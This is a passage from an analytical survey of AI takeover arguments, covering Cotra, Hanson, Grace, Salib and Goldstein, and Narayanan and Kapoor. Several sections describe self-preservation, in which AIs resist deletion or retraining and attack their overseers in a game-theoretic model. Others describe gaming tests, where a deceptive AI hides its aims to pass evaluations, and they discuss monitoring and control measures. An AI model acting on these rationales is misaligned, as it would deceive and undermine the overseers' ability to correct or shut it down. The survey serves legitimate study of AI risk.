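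Karnofsky doesn't claim to know how the hopes and difficulties balance out, but he has little sympathy for estimates of the chance of takeover below 10 percent or above 90. Relaxing Cotra's assumptions turned a conclusion of "more likely than not" into a very wide range, which suggests that the conclusion depended heavily on those assumptions.

### The assumptions in 2026

The assumption that HFDT scales far looks much stronger than it did. In 2022 a machine-learning researcher put the chance of such training producing an AI that could do all the work of science at approximately zero, because the method had succeeded only on short tasks with frequent, accurate feedback. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mathematics suits this kind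 of training unusually well, since a proof is much easier to check than to find. Companies also use a lot of automatic scoring now, but Cotra expected that and included it in her definition of HFDT.

The assumption of a naive safety effort fits recent events less well. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore tested for more than everyday faults and shelved the model because of what it found. Karnofsky also sees more to do than when he wrote his essays. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of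 opportunities to make AI safer*, he describes many concrete safety projects in a field that used to be mostly theory.

The shelving is weaker evidence about racing forward, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and customers waited about a month longer than planned. Cotra would also want to know why the successor passed. It may be better aligned, but a company that keeps revising its models until one passes will eventually release one that is either safe or good at tests, and passing alone doesn't show which.

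On November 30, OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal directly challenges Cotra's racing assumption, because companies that kept such an agreement would pause before the point the assumption describes.

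The proposal needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by reward).

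Cotra's story makes that last objection especially serious. Alex learns to predict text early on, and learns to play the training game later, when it is trained with rewards. A cap on prediction training would leave the later stage unlimited, and companies might put more effort into that stage, which she considers the most dangerous part of training.

So far these are only proposals, and Altman and Brockman's plan would also need the agreement of competitors who might gain by refusing. There is also some reason to doubt the companies' commitment to outside checks. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, described technology companies that say one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require independent audits. Since the lobbying is evidence against companies pausing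 and the shelved model is evidence for it, Cotra's assumption remains roughly what she said it was, a possibility that people can still prevent.

### How the scenario treats each check

| Check | Cotra's post | Karnofsky's essays |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the makers | Sets pauses aside by assumption, then argues that they may not happen | Set it aside at first, then hope for standards and monitoring |
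| Law on the AI | Folds it into the AIs' ability to defeat humanity | Argue briefly that AIs could hide behind human owners |
| Markets | Argues that they cure visible faults but add to the pressure to race | Argue that competition discourages caution |
| Rival AIs | Leaves them out of the setup, and doubts them in a footnote | Argue that they might cooperate against people, but that people might use some to supervise others |

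Liability and insurance play no part in Cotra's story. Her assumptions would rule out a law that forced Magma to stop, but they don't settle what Magma would do if it had to buy insurance against a catastrophe in order to continue. An insurer might refuse to cover a system it didn't understand, however good the system's record.

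## Critics who argue from corporations, law and trade

All four writers treat law mainly as a restraint that a strong enough AI would evade or overpower. But law also protects those who obey it and lets strangers trade without fear of robbery, so an AI might have its own reasons to preserve the law. Hanson, who had told Yudkowsky that growth from AI would spread through the economy, made this argument in blog posts starting around 2009.

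### A nation in which to retire

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson describes asking his students what kind of robots they would like. Most wanted weak, stupid ones that would be easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop were willing to accept very capable robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought this missed the big picture. People who have to emigrate, he argued, look for a country where their skills are in demand, goods are cheap and the law keeps theft and violence in check. They don't look for feeble residents or choose a country from surveys of what its residents believe.

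As long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be as capable as possible, because capable neighbours make better trading partners. Later, when people have few skills to sell, he thinks choosing which AIs to live with is more like choosing a country to retire in, since retirees mostly need the residents to respect their property. If AIs keep the peace with people using the same law they use among themselves, he expects human savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

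Commenters asked why such AIs wouldn't exterminate everyone. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they could organise it, but that blond people might be killed next. He argued that workers don't rob retirees because coordinating would be difficult, each worker would fear being in the next group of victims, and the retirees would hear of the plan early and retaliate.

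In an invented example, people own 1 percent of the world's wealth, and AIs that own 60 percent consider taking the human share and dividing it among themselves. Each would become 1.7 percent richer. But an AI would expect to lose wealth by joining in if the precedent raised its own chance of losing everything later by more than about 1.6 percentage points.

That bet is bad only if the AIs really fear a next time. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post that partly concedes Hanson's point, explains when they would. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. The commitment holds while no agent is stronger than all the others combined, since an agent that strong can ignore the law. Even without such an agent, three agents that hold half the world's power between them can conspire more easily than millions can. But a great many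 powerful AIs might uphold the law much as people do now, even with humans too weak to contribute.

The main worry in the post is that the line between people and machines is about as obvious as a dividing line can be. If every AI expects the others to side against humans, none needs to organise a secret plot or fear that its own group will be next. The post therefore recommends a wide variety of robots and human-machine mixtures, all under one law. Hanson had also noticed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he thought it might be especially unwise to treat emulated human minds as property.

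Retirees are also an easy test of what law can do, because most people are fond of some retirees. A harder test is how societies treat people whom the majority would not mind robbing. The post suggests that law usually gives even hated minorities some protection, but presents this as a guess based on little research. But governments have often passed laws to strip a minority of its property, and order did not break down for everyone else.

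Hanson made a similar case for contracts in *Chalmers Reply #2*. The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that AIs, and all the systems those AIs built, would always have benign values. Hanson thought it easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve specific loyalties. A commenter objected that property is only a social convention, and that human conventions might not outlast human power.

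Hanson's complaint about the workshop was that people who worried about AI's values were neglecting law. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's takeover stories, in which the AI never considers what it might lose by destroying the legal order. It is less fair to Bostrom, who later argued that sanctions need a balance of power and devoted much of a chapter to a world where property law survives. The best reply to Hanson is Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligences would collude. If AIs can make binding agreements by reading one another's code, they can agree to rob humans but not each other. Hanson's argument hardly applies to Cotra's scenario, where the AIs are all copies of one model and have no rivals to fear.

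The outcome Hanson considers good might count as a failure for Carlsmith, whose fifth premise covers permanent disempowerment whether or not anyone dies. Retirees with a comfortable income but no say in how their country develops have lost most of their power. Hanson's argument is therefore better evidence that people would survive than that they would stay in charge.

### The same argument about corporations

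Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in an argument she pieced together from many conversations and readings. In one test, she replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument to see whether the conclusion is still believable.

| Premise | About AI | About corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They pursue goals | People will build goal-directed AIs because they are economically useful | People set up goal-directed corporations for the same reason |
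| The goals are bad | Nobody knows how to choose a useful goal that is also safe, or how to instil it reliably. An AI told to maximise revenue might serve its owner well for a time, then harm society | Nobody can choose a perfectly safe goal for a corporation or guarantee that it sticks to one. A corporation that maximises revenue might do the same |
| They take control | AIs more intelligent than any person would take over quickly, through technology and strategy, or slowly, by accumulating resources | Corporations more capable than any person would take over in the same ways |
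| Conclusion | The future will very likely be bad | The future will very likely be bad |

A few details, such as those about machine learning, do not apply to corporations, but Grace doesn't think those details are essential. Corporations do seek power and cause harm, yet few people expect them to end civilisation. Aschenbrenner had made a similar point about China and Amazon in his review of Carlsmith.

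Grace anticipates the reply that corporations may be safe because they consist of humans, who can partly rein them in, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. If so, Grace argues, the argument about AI has to include these differences, so that readers can check whether they really separate AIs from corporations. Grace's objection is that the basic argument lacks an explanation of why the things that restrain corporations would not restrain AIs.

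Corporations differ from AIs in some large ways. A corporation that wanted to poison a city would need many employees to help, and any of them could call the police. Its managers can go to prison, and they need a livable world too. A corporation also has to recruit and train people to grow, whereas an AI can copy itself onto any hardware it can get.

But even with loyalty and rapid copying, an AI would have to outmatch governments to escape their control, which no corporation does today. A corporation can outthink any one person, but not every other company and state combined. The East India Company came closest. It had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. So a corporation can conquer weaker opponents and still lose its power to a stronger state. The parallel suggests that the balance of power matters more than whether the agent is a company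 or a machine.

Grace also doubts that AIs slightly cleverer than people would gain much power, noting that "MENSA isn't a major force in the world." A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it.

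An AI twice as clever as anyone else might therefore get a larger share of existing technology without having technology twice as good. It could also be short of money and allies. Its owners would probably keep what it earned, and people who couldn't tell what it wanted might prefer to give important work to humans with AI tools. The AI should be compared with those humans, since they would be much more capable than people without such tools.

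Grace allows for an exception. If no mathematician can solve problems above a certain difficulty, neither can all of them together, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could outdo the whole profession. If finding security holes is more like mathematics than like the Manhattan Project, a small advantage could matter a great deal. And many AIs working together might outdo an organisation even if no single one could. Grace accepts that AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could take over, but thinks the amount of AI labour is an empirical question left out of the basic argument.

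The charge of silence applies more to the bare argument than to any of the four writers. Bostrom explicitly contrasts leaky human organisations with an AI whose parts are perfectly loyal. Yudkowsky and Cotra suppose an AI side so strong that the comparison with today's corporations no longer holds. The charge applies most to Carlsmith, because he does not assume a huge lead. But he concedes that beating the best individuals is different from beating the best organisations, and he puts the probability of disempowerment at only 40 percent even after a trillion dollars of damage. Grace, whose conclusion is close to Carlsmith's, considers the risk a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

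### Why humans and AIs might attack each other

In one of Grace's hopeful scenarios, AIs stay weak partly because they cannot own property or earn wages. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the same lack of rights gives AIs a reason to attack. They accept much of the case for catastrophe, but think that current law contributes to the danger and that people could change the law.

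They focus on AIs of *moderate power*, which are too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to defeat humanity without significant losses. Under current law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI cannot pursue its own goals after the company deletes it, so it has a reason to resist. Police and perhaps soldiers would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too.

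Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game between humans and AIs in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attacker would aim to disempower the other side permanently, since anything less would invite a counterattack. In each cell below, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
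|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although mutual peace would have given each 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

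Punishing AIs for bad behaviour would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find it fragile. In their example, humans keep exploiting AIs but must treat them well enough that obedience is worth 1,500 to the AIs and 3,500 to humans. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. The AIs might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

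Only the order of the numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible. A company plausibly gains by shutting down a misaligned AI that won't fight back. It is more disputable that an AI gains by attacking peaceful humans, an assumption close to the claim about power-seeking that Thorstad rejects. An AI with modest aims might prefer peace to conquest. Mutual attack would then no longer be inevitable, though fear of a human attack could still lead to it.

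### What contracts and property could change

Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it, as corporations already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked, and a company could no longer confiscate what the AI had earned. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, but they could not enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because no court would be left after a successful attack.

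In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can trade repeatedly. An attack brings at most 5,000 and ends the trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so sides that expect to trade for long enough do better by keeping the peace.

The calculation leaves out the chance that trade will break down. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round carries a chance *q* that trade ends, the expected total is 3 ÷ *q*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06 percent. If *q* is 0.1 percent, the total is 3,000, which is what peace was worth in the original game, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. With one trade a day, 0.06 percent a round is about 20 percent a year. An AI that expected humans to cancel its rights after the next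 election might well put the risk higher than that. Peace would be easier to sustain, though, if the gains from trade grew over time.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. An AI that values trade at 5,100 should attack if it sees more than a 9 percent chance that humans will. At 10,000, the threshold rises to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here as well, by signalling that humans understand the gains from trade and intend to cooperate.

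They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. These results make it believable that trade reduces violence, but they come from conflicts in which neither side could cheaply replace the other's workers. Even under that condition, trade does not guarantee peace, since the countries that went to war in 1914 had traded heavily with one another.

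The proposal exposes a weakness in Carlsmith's comparison with Bob the contractor. Bob behaves partly because his employer pays him and he can keep the money. An AI has no legal claim to anything it earns, so it lacks one of Bob's main reasons to be honest. Carlsmith says little about letting an AI own things.

### How long people would have something to sell

The peace depends on AIs continuing to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein accept that people could sell their land and other resources only once, so in the long run AIs would have to want human labour for the peace to last. They rely on comparative advantage to explain why AIs might want it. For example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines, because people do not need advanced chips to live and steering repair robots would use computing time that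 could go to finding primes. MIRI thinks comparative advantage would not protect people from a superintelligence.

If the AI is short of energy instead, the argument fails. People need energy to survive, so the AI would do better to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark." They hope a very capable AI would solve energy shortages, perhaps with fusion reactors. But people also need land and materials, and the argument would fail in the same way if the AI were short of either.

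Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that the weaker side will live well, since the work it does best may not pay enough to cover food. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) addressed a common response to his argument that artificial general intelligence would not make human labour worthless. The response is that horses must have had some comparative advantage over engines, yet their numbers collapsed.

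A LessWrong discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* raises the same objection as MIRI, that the stronger side might gain more by killing the weaker one and taking everything. One commenter added that European colonists had not traded much with Native Americans, and another called this wildly mistaken. The correction makes the example more worrying, because the colonists took most of the land despite the trade.

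Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on the costs of war as well. In their example, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. But if the AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could expect 76 percent from war and humans only 4 percent. Peace would still be better for both sides, but the AIs could demand a deal that left humans with little more than 4 percent, so people could lose most of their power even without a war.

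Salib and Goldstein concede that rights make no difference against an AI that could win while losing almost nothing: "We are dead either way." Their argument therefore does not answer Yudkowsky, or Bostrom's scenario of a decisive lead. It applies most directly to Carlsmith, whose APS systems need not be overwhelmingly powerful, and to Bostrom's worlds with several AIs. It does not refute Cotra either, because giving Alex property would be the kind of special countermeasure that she assumes nobody takes. Salib and Goldstein agree with these writers that conflict is the default and do not accuse them of overlooking law, but they trace the conflict partly to rules that people could rewrite.

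Rights could backfire by letting a moderately powerful AI buy the means to become unbeatable. Salib and Goldstein answer that, in their model, conflict is almost certain without rights, so granting them can only delay or prevent it. This answer holds only if the model is right. If people could otherwise keep such an AI under control, as Grace's argument suggests they might, giving it money would create a new danger.

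Salib and Goldstein would reduce this danger by attaching duties to the rights. AIs would have to report how they use their computing power and could not improve themselves without human oversight. They would have no right to copy themselves or keep secrets. Fines would begin to work, because the AIs would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. Losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people.

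*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (late 2026) answers the fear that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. It argues that courts already balance rights against each other, and that an AI could have rights and still be lawfully shut down after due process. This would help people keep some power over AIs, but it would also give AIs less reason for trust. An AI would have to believe that courts would not order its shutdown merely because a better model had come along.

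*Against Coercion* (2026) applies the case for rights to superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein concentrate on moderately powerful AIs, though they think rights could also restrain a superintelligence that still had something to lose from war and to gain from trade. The paper proposes that AIs have ownership that nobody could take away, both of their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computers they need. AIs would then value the law because it protected them from one another, much as Hanson expected. The argument requires several comparable AIs. It also assumes that systems trained on all of human culture would respond to reasons and would probably not want paperclips, so it partly relies on the shared values that Hanson hoped to do without.

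Someone would also have to build AIs that could keep their earnings. In episode 44 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), Salib discussed whether companies could profit from building them. A company that has spent billions training a model expects to own what the model produces. If AIs with rights earned their makers less, competition would favour companies in countries that granted AIs no rights, and those companies' AIs would still have reason to attack.

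## The normal-technology view and the replies to it

Hanson, Salib and Goldstein look for reasons a powerful AI might leave people alone. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep AI from becoming that powerful. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

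### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to catastrophe into two steps. First, AI systems become so capable that they acquire great power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. Then people lose control of these systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to grow indefinitely, so preventing a loss of control requires blocking one of the steps.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence expect a capable enough AI to get power whatever anyone does, and hope alignment will stop powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect less from alignment and want to keep capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

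Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about power that people give to an AI, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky write mostly about power that an AI takes, and much of their disagreement comes from this difference. Suppose a hospital has an AI that chooses treatments better than any of its doctors but can only print suggestions for them. This AI is very capable but has almost no power. It could gain power if the hospital let it order drugs by itself, or if it broke into the hospital's computers and ordered them without permission.

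In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis in terms very close to the idea of an external check. They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual conception of superintelligence. They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could be far above us, and they think AI should be compared with people who use AI. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of better tools and knowledge. If AI is another such tool, each advance in AI also makes people more capable. They therefore expect that there are few real-world tasks in which AI will outclass people as thoroughly as it does in chess.

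"AI as Normal Technology" presents its picture of the future as the most likely kind, without attaching probabilities. The AI in that future is far more advanced than today's, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what would come after it. Their reassurance therefore covers only a limited period, and they do not say when it ends.

### How people would withhold power

Organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 examples of software used to predict what individual people would do, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check before use. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was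 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Danger also slows learning. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much companies could expand each round of road testing. Even harmless changes can take a long time. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it.

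Organisations also test a system on minor work before they trust it with anything important. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone considered letting it run a factory.

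Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of the effort to keep people in control, since a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that markets sometimes reward carelessness. Companies in the American garment, meatpacking and steamboat industries all raced to the bottom on safety, as Carlsmith fears AI companies might. The companies could do this because other people bore the costs and customers could not judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended once regulation forced companies to bear the costs themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to do the same for AI, industry by industry.

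Other mechanisms limit what a system can do after deployment. The computer security principle of *least privilege* gives each program access only to what it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock exchanges adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Companies already have financial controls that prevent any one employee from moving large sums, and these would also hinder an AI.

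Finally, AI can help defenders. Google has used language models to find flaws in widely used software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best protection against AI-written scam emails is better filtering and safer browsers, since a request for a persuasive email doesn't show how the user will use the email. They expect the same defences to protect against a misaligned AI.

Slow adoption, markets and regulation constrain the people who build and use AI, which limits how much power they hand over to it. If an AI tries to take power, defence depends on access limits, circuit breakers and computer security, and there is less evidence that these would work. They have a good record against faulty software and human criminals, but nobody knows how well they would work against a much more capable opponent.

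### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's main case study of markets and regulation compares four companies that developed self-driving cars.

| Company | Approach to safety | Result when they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious, with voluntary openness | Best safety record, ahead of Cruise |
| Cruise | More aggressive | Lost its licence and was due to close in 2025 |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |
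| Tesla | Aggressive, accused of testing on its customers | Faced lawsuits and regulators, outcome open |

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety helped self-driving car companies succeed. This is plausible for Cruise, since a company cannot operate without a licence. But four companies are a small sample, and the outcome for one of them was still undecided. Waymo also had a very rich parent company, which could have helped it to be both careful and successful.

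Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social problems. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on such algorithms. Market forces did not prevent this, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why social media differs from cars. First, when a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Second, societies have had over a century to develop safety standards for transport. In the early decades of cars, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

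Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A misaligned AI could resemble either. If it makes clumsy attempts to steal money, someone will trace the theft and the developer will suffer, as the self-driving car company Cruise did, but there will be no incident to investigate if it behaves well for years while people come to depend on it. The self-driving comparison supports their optimism only if dangerous systems cause visible harm while they are still weak.

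Narayanan and Kapoor are also fairly relaxed about competition between countries. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mainly hurts the country that has it. They think a government that neglects AI safety will likewise harm mostly its own people. This is reasonable for faulty medical software or delivery robots, but an AI takeover would also harm other countries, so a careless country would suffer only part of the harm it caused.

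"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. Bales and colleagues gave the example of an army that lets an AI control its drones. An army that fears defeat has much less reason than a hospital to spend years on trials, so the essay's argument from slow adoption may be weakest for military AI, where the most power is at stake.

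### Which arguments rest on "dubious assumptions"

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements showed which.

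Narayanan and Kapoor write that the fear of AI catastrophically misinterpreting commands "relies on dubious assumptions about how technology is deployed in the real world". They are criticising the argument about the *paperclip maximiser*, an AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources to carry it out. They doubt that anyone would give a system important powers before it had shown common sense in minor work. They separately discuss AIs that deceive people.

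The essay sets out a worldview rather than going through the catastrophe literature text by text, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to answer every counterargument. Whether the charge is fair therefore depends on which text a reader has in mind.

This criticism fits Cotra's scenario best. Her fictional company puts a vast number of copies of one model to work on research and soon cannot follow what they are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations avoid leaps of this kind. But Cotra only assumes that companies would behave like this, so the criticism is a reason to doubt that her scenario will happen, but it does not undermine her argument about what would follow if they did. Her model does not take instructions too literally either, and it passes every test the company can devise.

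Bostrom, who made the paperclip example famous, addresses the process that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. His chapter on the treacherous turn describes an AI that people come to trust because it does well in test after test, and he argues that this process can fail.

Yudkowsky's takeover stories depend very little on deployment. The AI in them starts with only an internet connection and a few people who will do what it asks, and acquires whatever else it needs. To answer him, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that capability alone would not give an AI that much power.

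Carlsmith asks at length why anyone would deploy a dangerous system and gives reasons on both sides, so the charge of making assumptions does not fit him. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead object that his probabilities have no sound basis. An insurer can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.

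The remark about deployment therefore mostly fails as a criticism of these four writers. The essay makes a better criticism when it separates capability from power. Bostrom defines an AI's superpowers by how far it outclasses everyone else, so in his takeover chapter a capable AI is powerful by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the step from capability to power needs an argument.

### An AI that hides its aims

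The central reply to the normal-technology view is that gradual testing removes only the systems that reveal their faults. An AI that hides its aims would pass, and every success would earn it more trust and access. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply. They accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that better AI also improves the detection of deception, that defenders can examine a system's internal workings, and that if one layer of defence fails, others remain.

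Repeated tests could help a great deal even if each one were weak. Suppose each stage of adoption has a 5 percent chance of exposing a deceptive AI. If the chances are independent, 20 stages would expose it 64 percent of the time and 50 stages 92 percent of the time. On this view, slow adoption helps because it provides more stages. But an AI that can recognise a test would pass all of them for the same reason, so later tests would add little to the first. Whether deception is an ordinary engineering problem depends largely on whether people can devise tests that don't all fail for the same reason.

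Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) argue in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that ordinary security is a poor model for this problem. They had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. They note that the CIA no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, so it works hard to find out whose side they are on. They compare this work to alignment.

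Alexander and colleagues borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. In the joke, a good password protects against everyone else, but nothing protects against Mossad. Alexander and colleagues think a superhuman AI would be like Mossad, so the sensible plan is to avoid having it as an enemy. They agree that access limits and monitoring are very useful while AI is close to human level, because these measures give people time to find something better.

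The joke exaggerates, since intelligence services do fail against well-defended targets. The point about spies is stronger, because although an organisation can limit the harm any one employee can do, it has to give somebody enough access to be useful, and the same will be true of AI.

Alexander and colleagues also dispute the claim about slow adoption. They think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Shortly before they wrote, the chatbot Grok had started calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its owners took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

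In their scenario, the adopters who matter are AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can immediately use its newest model for its own research, because it has the necessary skills and little regulation prevents it. If that research led to a much more capable AI, slow adoption by cautious hospitals would make no difference.

Alexander and colleagues also object to the category of speculative risk. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely too, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat that risk as a different kind of uncertainty. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Alexander and colleagues also recall that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a global coronavirus pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. They acknowledge that other scares proved unfounded, such as the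 one over Halley's Comet in 1910. They argue only that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's later answers

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander mostly talks past them. For him, the main question is whether AI will soon improve itself in an accelerating loop. They barely discussed this because they think the real bottlenecks lie outside the AI, which cannot overcome them by redesigning itself. They also say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

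The first answer works better for the economy than for security. However clever an AI becomes, it may still have to wait for drug trials, new factories and changes in the law before it can transform medicine or industry, but it can break into a badly defended computer without waiting for any of these. The limit there is the quality of the defences, which people would have to improve as fast as AI improved.

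They answer the point about aggressive users by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, how often and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on any given day. Doctors also have reasons to be careful that a chatbot's owners do not, including malpractice suits and professional codes.

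Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, because their beliefs support one another, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. In a footnote, they add that being wrong wholesale is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

Other critics object to the word "normal". The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which AI automates growing parts of most jobs, would be highly abnormal. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), worries that AI is much less knowable than electricity or the internet. The name does invite misunderstanding, but the argument about checks depends on whether institutions can control AI, however strange life becomes.

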